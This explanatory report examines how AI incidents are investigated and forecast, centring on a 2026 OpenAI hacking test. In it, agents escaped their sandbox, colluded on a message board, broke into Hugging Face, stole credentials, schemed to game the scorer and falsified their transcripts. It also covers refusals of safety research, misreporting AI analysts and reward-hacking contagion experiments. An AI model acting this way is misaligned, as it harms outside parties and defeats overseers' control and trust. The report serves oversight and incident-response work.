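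METR is the most active outside investigator of incidents inside companies. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for this work. In government, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers tests of three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5. AISI found that some refused to help with certain kinds of safety research. Anthropic later looked into similar refusals in a newer model and suggested that the model may have taken the requests for attempts to get round its safeguards. Outsiders would need access to the model to check Anthropic's explanation.

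People outside a company can still find some incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search public evidence for AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users did not choose. Such searches can reveal cases that a developer missed or kept quiet about, but explaining them usually requires records that only the developer has. The warning-shot essay describes model forensics as underfunded and recommends that researchers practise on today's lazy and overeager models. With that practice, investigators will need less time to choose experiments when a serious case arises.

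## How the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was investigated

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, some of the agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. This is probably the best-documented AI incident so far. Both companies published accounts of it, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. The dates in these accounts show how long each part of the assessment took.

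The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to break into pieces of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck began using an internal service as a message board, where they looked together for ways to cheat. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

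### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed one agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, but advised that the test could continue.

On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service they were using as a message board. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. The rebuild also cleared the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

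Monitoring had therefore worked at least twice before the attack, but OpenAI failed to assess the findings correctly. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security problem with a known fix, much as Australian officials treated their own AI incident as an ordinary hack. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

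### Two companies with half the evidence each

The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it detect the intrusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday 13 July. By then the attack had slowed, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on Sunday. METR could not establish why they stopped, so luck may have limited the damage.

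Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI tested that month, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

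When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack almost by accident, while investigating unusual use of credentials on its own network that a monitor had flagged on 19 July. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and the same outside account, in its own investigation.

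The two companies were in contact three days before they realised they were investigating the same incident. Neither has said when Hugging Face found the server name. If Hugging Face had the name by 17 July, the companies could have learned this that day by comparing a short list of servers and accounts.

The agents meanwhile continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets, if somebody had rated the alert as severe.

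OpenAI also had trouble working out where the research model was running. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

### The timing model applied

| Event | Date | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 July | 2 |
| OpenAI's monitor raises the alert | 19 July | 8 |
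| OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 20 July | 9 |
| Outside investigators arrive | 29 July | 18 |
| They receive a nearly complete set of transcripts | 15 August | 35 |
| They submit their revised report after the last visit | 19 August | 39 |
| OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 26 August | 46 |

Under the timing model, the outside investigators' report took 8 days for noticing, 27 for getting access to the data, and 4 for tools and analysis. The 27 days overstate the delay caused by access, because the team also built tools and studied partial data during that time. Still, the team rewrote much of its report within days of receiving the fuller data, which suggests that access slowed it more than analysis did. OpenAI's redactions and final edits took up the last week.

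Forty-six days was far too late to help stop the attack, which only Hugging Face did in time, but it was probably soon enough to help OpenAI decide when to restart its research. OpenAI received the first draft on 1 August, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the report came out. Other companies could have used the findings sooner. Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

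### Six days on site

The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its role. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

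OpenAI invited the team voluntarily. The Alabama attorney general's office did not subpoena the company until the week the reports came out.

Six of the agreement's seven questions closely followed the framework that METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the agents might behave worse in other circumstances, what role training had played, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, so the outside investigators could explain what the agents had done, but only OpenAI examined its own failures.

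| Visit | Data | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Messages traced to their writers, and a better understanding of the agents' reasoning |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | The agents' joint projects in order, and the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

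The agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them, so the 1.2 million entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit, which left almost no time to study it.

The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described agents that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

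OpenAI's August summary still emphasizes the agents' search for solutions more than their preoccupation with the scorer, though it describes both. A company that thought the agents were mainly looking for solutions might just hide the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### What a sample of 100 messages showed

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they used the message board to check whether the company had given them all the relevant transcripts. If a message's writer was missing from the transcripts, they were incomplete. The team drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. The team used the share it could trace to estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered.

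In the first sample, taken around the second visit, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and traced the writers of 25%. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, it estimated that the investigators had been working with roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

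OpenAI then collected a fuller set by searching its records for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a particular agent. It could not find the source of the last one.

The uncertainty in such a sample is roughly:

*margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the share of messages traced and *n* is the number in the sample. The margin is about 5 percentage points both for 93 out of 100 and for OpenAI's 25% of 300 messages. For the first result, three out of 15, it is about 20 points, so that sample was enough to show a serious gap but not to measure it.

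METR concluded that the agents in its final set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it. The transcripts captured less because some ended early or lost a stretch when an agent's environment reset.

The method cannot detect an agent that never posted on the main board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. Its results depend on the accuracy of the copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

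Even so, this test is useful to any investigator who relies on the company under investigation for evidence. It requires only two records collected in different ways, and a team could run it on the first day.

### AI agents as investigators

No team of people could have read all the transcripts. Most were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, the full set would come to 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly five billion words. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 160 years to finish it.

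The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety filters interfered with the work at first, as they had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the investigators access without those filters. OpenAI also raised the investigators' token limit from 40 million a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. At the assumed transcript length, reading every transcript once would take 2.7 hours at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest.

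That speed mattered because the team went through the whole set twelve times. On each sweep, the model looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated the passages it found from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports for the investigators. The team used one sweep to look for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

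AI agents also helped to fill a gap in the records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but not for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those before the investigation ended. The team searched for places where an agent in the transcripts had happened to see the current time, then estimated the times in between. When tested on about 139,000 known times, the estimates had a median error of 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The known times came disproportionately from stretches with many clock readings, so errors elsewhere were probably larger.

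Few of the AI agents' other results had such a clear test. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts could also be too lenient in judging the agents. During the attack, one agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

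GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR did not see the model lie about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. Repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model and comparing the results would be a partial safeguard. Sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor would be hard to arrange, but investigators could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers, as Hugging Face did on its own computers.

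The investigators acknowledged that they had to take much of their AI agents' work on trust. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. For three of the twelve sweeps, the team did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

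### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, and METR received only one transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July.

The team also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had encrypted it and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out experiments on the model. A facility with no outside connections might have made such experiments safe enough, but a company would have to build and test it before an incident.

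OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

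Neither report includes the exact instructions given to the agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report omits them. METR says the instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness in each target, so the agents knew they were breaking the rules. But without the exact wording, other researchers cannot check whether the instructions encouraged the behaviour, as they did in some of the blackmail tests.

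METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The two reports broadly agree, but both rely on records that OpenAI collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate records.

### What was ready and what people improvised

| | Ready before the attack | Improvised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Security monitors, and chain-of-thought monitors for other kinds of work | Chain-of-thought monitoring of tests like this one |
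| Records | Transcripts with the agents' full reasoning | The time of each action, and a search for all the relevant transcripts |
| Access | METR's working relationship with OpenAI from its study earlier in the year | The questions, dates and rules on redaction |
| Tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Access without filters, higher limits, and software to decode messages and trace their writers |
| People | OpenAI's security staff and METR's evaluators | A team of three, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers |
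| Decisions | A general plan for AI safety incidents | Clear rules on when to stop a test because of a model's behaviour |

Keeping the transcripts was the most valuable preparation. OpenAI had kept enough for outsiders to reconstruct most of what a thousand agents did and much of their reasoning, even though nobody had designed the records for that purpose. Microsoft had not kept enough records for a similar reconstruction after the 2023 email intrusion.

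Much of the improvisation went well, and METR praised OpenAI for sharing more data than it had first planned and for making staff available during a crisis. But the improvisation depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and another company could have stopped cooperating after the first visit, when the investigators had only a small part of the evidence.

### What a prepared team could have learned sooner

The easiest improvement would have been a shared record of strange behaviour by agents, which would have required no new technology. A person who read the observations from May alongside the alert of 27 June would have known, two weeks before the attack, that agents were repeatedly getting round their limits and working together. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

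OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitors, had they been running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it checked, and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring methods, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would have worked. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and those who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

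The outside investigators could have had nearly complete data up to 25 days sooner, 10 days after the attack began instead of 35. With terms agreed in advance, they might have arrived on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role, instead of 29 July. If OpenAI had also been able to find every transcript connected with a particular service, they could have had this data on their first day instead of on 15 August.

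The real saving would probably have been smaller. OpenAI's staff were still containing the incident in the first week, and the investigators learned during their first two visits what to ask for. A team that had practised on an earlier case would have known to ask for times and a coverage check at the start. It would still have needed people to read the results, and three people could not read everything their AI agents wrote.

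Other companies will probably need such teams. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

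## Forecasting how an AI crisis will develop

An investigation explains what an AI system has already done, and a test measures what it can do today. An official deciding whether to warn two hundred companies also has to estimate what will happen next. This estimate can be any of three kinds of forecast, which need different methods.

| Forecast | Example | Main methods | When forecasters learn if they were right |
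|---|---|---|---|
| When a dangerous capability will appear | When could a freely downloadable model break into a well-defended network? | Extending trends in test scores | With each new model |
| How likely an incident is | Will another developer's agents break into an outside company this quarter? | Past frequency, and the judgement of people or AI | After months, or never for the rarest events |
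| How a live incident will spread and what it will cost | How many more companies will this fault reach by Friday? | Models of contact and exposure | Within hours or days |

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. Test scores may show that next year's models could attack a power company, but not whether anyone will use them to do it or how many homes would lose electricity.

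### Extending a trend in capability

The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs, as in AISI's measure of hacking ability. METR's tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes.

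The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecast needs only a starting point and a doubling time:

*future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time)*

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on which years it includes. Extrapolated one year from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times produce very different forecasts.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
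|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is close to the middle forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then. In 2025, forecasters had no sure way to choose the right forecast. The starting point, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, was also uncertain. Its margin of error ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone widens the middle forecast to between 20 and 84 hours.

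Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Opus 4.6, was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to challenge it. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite.

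METR added longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update also covers work that a computer cannot easily mark, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend is therefore probably a better guide to hacking, where an attack either works or fails, than to a long campaign that depends on judgement.

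Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The trend may also be speeding up because AI now does part of the research. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A forecaster outside the company would struggle to check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic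 in October 2026*, 2026). Public scores also suggest acceleration, though less precisely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted on a general capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Forecasters can't use these trends to estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive until someone defines what counts as dangerous. An agency could pick a threshold, such as completing a simulated attack that takes an expert 20 hours, and record how close each new model comes. This would tell the agency more than a general trend in software tasks, which can fail to show a sudden improvement in a particular skill.

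### How soon anyone could download it

Forecasters can also track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, as AISI did for hacking. One way is to look up when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Using this method, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

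If the hacking gap stays the same, an attack that only the best closed model can carry out in December 2026 will be within reach of anyone with suitable computers by about June or July 2027. A planner who used Raschka's general figure would expect it in March.

However, the estimate measures how long today's open models took to catch up with closed ones, and the next open model may take more or less time. It also counts that time from when the public could first test the closed model. Companies have stronger models that they have not released, so somebody with access to those could give earlier warning.

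### Scoring a forecast

Trends help least with questions such as whether a company will withdraw its model this week. For these, forecasters combine past frequencies with what they know about the case and give a probability. The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, a forecaster answers three questions about an AI incident.

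| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the developer suspend the model within a day? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will a second company report the same fault within a week? | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Will a regulator order a recall within a month? | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | **0.31** |

The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but did worse than someone answering 50% every time, because the recall happened after a forecast of 10%. That forecast may still have been sound, since one in ten events that deserve a 10% forecast should happen. Separating a forecaster's skill from luck takes many questions.

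### Professionals against bots

A forecasting bot is a program that gives a language model a question, usually with recent news, and asks for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On its points scale, zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results so far.

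| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very likely even between equally good teams). Individual professionals still had an edge, with four of the ten beating every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of the ten best nearly tied with the professionals but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An agency that wanted machine forecasts in an emergency would therefore need to know beforehand which bots to use.

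A separate contest, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one of 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026 the two sides were probably level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that sells AI forecasting, thinks the best language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete.

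*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, argues that a bot could do well on the benchmark by mostly copying prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. On some questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. In the first hours of an AI incident, there may be no market to copy, or only one with a few poorly informed bets.

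### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Forecasters have been less accurate about AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
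| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

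Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd attributes several personal forecasting errors to one mistaken assumption, that the faster progress that began in 2024 would slow down again. Errors with a shared cause are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of unrelated errors, but a planner who relied on all of those forecasts would be just as badly off.

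A different group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for three other tests were also close. But the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking and the one most relevant to an AI crisis, was 20 percentage points too low.

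The record suggests preparing for a dangerous capability well before the median forecast date, but it doesn't show that harm will arrive equally early. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People have to decide to use a capability before it leads to a disaster, and defenders can respond.

### Whether the skill carries over to rare crises

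Some questions that arise during an AI incident resemble those in forecasting tournaments. Bots and professionals have recently forecast how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Someone who is good at those questions could probably also estimate well whether a developer will suspend a model by Friday. That question has a clear answer, a near deadline and some precedents.

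Skill at forecasting rare disasters is hard to measure, partly because nobody can score enough of these forecasts. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.00008. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for treating a difference as real, only after about 2,000 such questions, about 20 of which would end in disaster. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would need about half as many questions.

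Past frequency is the natural starting point for less extreme incidents. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate:

*chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number)*

With three serious incidents in the past year, the expected number next month is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%. If the number of agents doubles and each remains as risky, the chance rises to 39%. The number of agents may grow much faster than that. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist. The count of past incidents is also uncertain, because companies took months to notice or disclose several of those in 2026.

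The same arithmetic gives almost no guidance on events that have never happened. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. By the rule for tests with no failures, this is consistent with any rate up to 0.75 a year. So forecasters have to rely on arguments, and they disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

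Forecasting skill probably carries over to short, specific questions about how people and companies will react, but much less to estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

### What an epidemic-style model would need

An AI failure can reach many places in different ways. If a fault is in the model itself, every copy has it from the beginning, so forecasters need a list of who uses the model and for what. If many companies depend on one AI service, an outage stops all of them at once. A failure spreads like a disease only if one affected system makes another more likely to fail, as happens with a computer worm.

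For that last kind, epidemiologists would want the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes:

*R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days the source stays active*

CDC's Ebola spreadsheet does the same calculation for patients instead of agents. In both cases, the outbreak grows only if the result is above 1.

| Part of the model | What it means for agents | Where the figure could come from |
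|---|---|---|
| Contacts | How many other agents read an agent's messages, code or files | Access logs for shared folders and message boards |
| Probability of transmission | How often a reader then behaves the same way | Experiments with the same models and tasks |
| Duration | How long the harmful message or the affected agent stays active | Times of posting, deletion and shutdown |
| Recovery | Whether a restarted or corrected agent can be affected again | Reruns after the fix |

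In a hypothetical case, ten agents a day read a malicious instruction in a shared file, 3% of them copy it into another file, and each copy stays up for four days. *R* is then 10 × 0.03 × 4 = 1.2, so the number of copies grows. If the operator finds and deletes each copy after two days, *R* falls to 0.6. A team with rough figures could see that faster deletion would stop the spread, even if it could not predict the final number of cases.

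### Cheating among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on this kind of spread. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

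In the largest of the 17 experiments, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256. Each could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent was planted to always cheat and 64 to always submit honest code, while the other 191 could do either. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached 12%.

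It is tempting to multiply six neighbours by 44% and announce that *R* is 2.6. The figures do not support this.

The 44% is the chance for an agent with *at least one* cheating neighbour, which is different from the chance per contact. If every such agent had exactly one cheating neighbour, the chance per contact would also be 44%. If all six neighbours were cheating and acted independently, a chance of about 9% per contact would produce the same result. Across that range, six contacts would cause between 0.55 and 2.6 new cases in a round, so the experiment isn't enough to tell even whether *R* is above 1.

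Many agents also started cheating without copying anyone. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the 191 agents cheated, or about 21. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 had not seen a cheat. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record. An epidemiologist would have to subtract cases that didn't come from copying before calculating *R*.

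Vaid counted every agent in each round, so an agent that kept cheating could be counted several times. The networks also ran too briefly to show how long cheating lasts. Other experiments provide limited evidence on this. After seeing a cheat marked as accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes. Replacing agents may therefore remove most of the effect, at least for this kind of task.

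The chance of transmission also varied greatly with the model and the circumstances. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In smaller tests, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. With an OpenAI model, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

To measure *R*, researchers would have to plant one case of cheating among agents that rarely cheat on their own, record who copied whom, and follow each chain until it ended. They would also need the number of contacts in a real company, which can't be measured in a laboratory network. Vaid's experiments already suggest posting a warning early. They also suggest removing a bad example altogether, because others can still copy one that is only marked as rejected, though Vaid did not test removal.

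### Estimating the cost

A cost estimate can be much simpler than a model of spread:

*loss = number exposed × share affected × average loss*

In the invoice example, 200 companies use the faulty agent. If it has changed bank details at 10% to 50% of them, and each affected company would lose $100,000 to $1 million, the total loss would be between $2 million and $100 million. That range is too wide for an insurer, but it may be narrow enough for a developer to decide whether to phone every customer that night.

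The estimate also helps the developer decide what to find out next. Checking a random sample of customers would narrow the range for the share affected, if the sample were large enough. If six out of 20 had altered bank details, the likely range would be roughly 12% to 54%, hardly better than the original guess, while six out of 60 would narrow it to about 4% to 21%. But the average loss contributes more of the uncertainty, so the developer might do better to ask all 200 customers for the size of this month's payments.

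This method misses indirect losses, such as a supplier that goes bankrupt because nobody paid it. Like PAGER's earthquake estimates, it also covers only the kind of harm its formula includes.

### Warning levels

Intelligence agencies watch for war by listing the signs that would precede it, such as troops moving to a border, and regularly checking for each one. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, applies this method to AI systems that people can no longer restrain. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It then sets out a scale.

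| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large |

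The scale gives officials and engineers a shared vocabulary, but it can be hard to apply, and two trained officials could easily report different levels to the same minister. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face stole credentials, falsified parts of their own records and coordinated with one another to get round their limits, which suggests Level 4. But IST's *Q&A* (2026) separates Levels 3 and 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation, and Hugging Face locked the agents out within two days, which suggests Level 3. The agents were also taking part in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1 if the scale is read literally.

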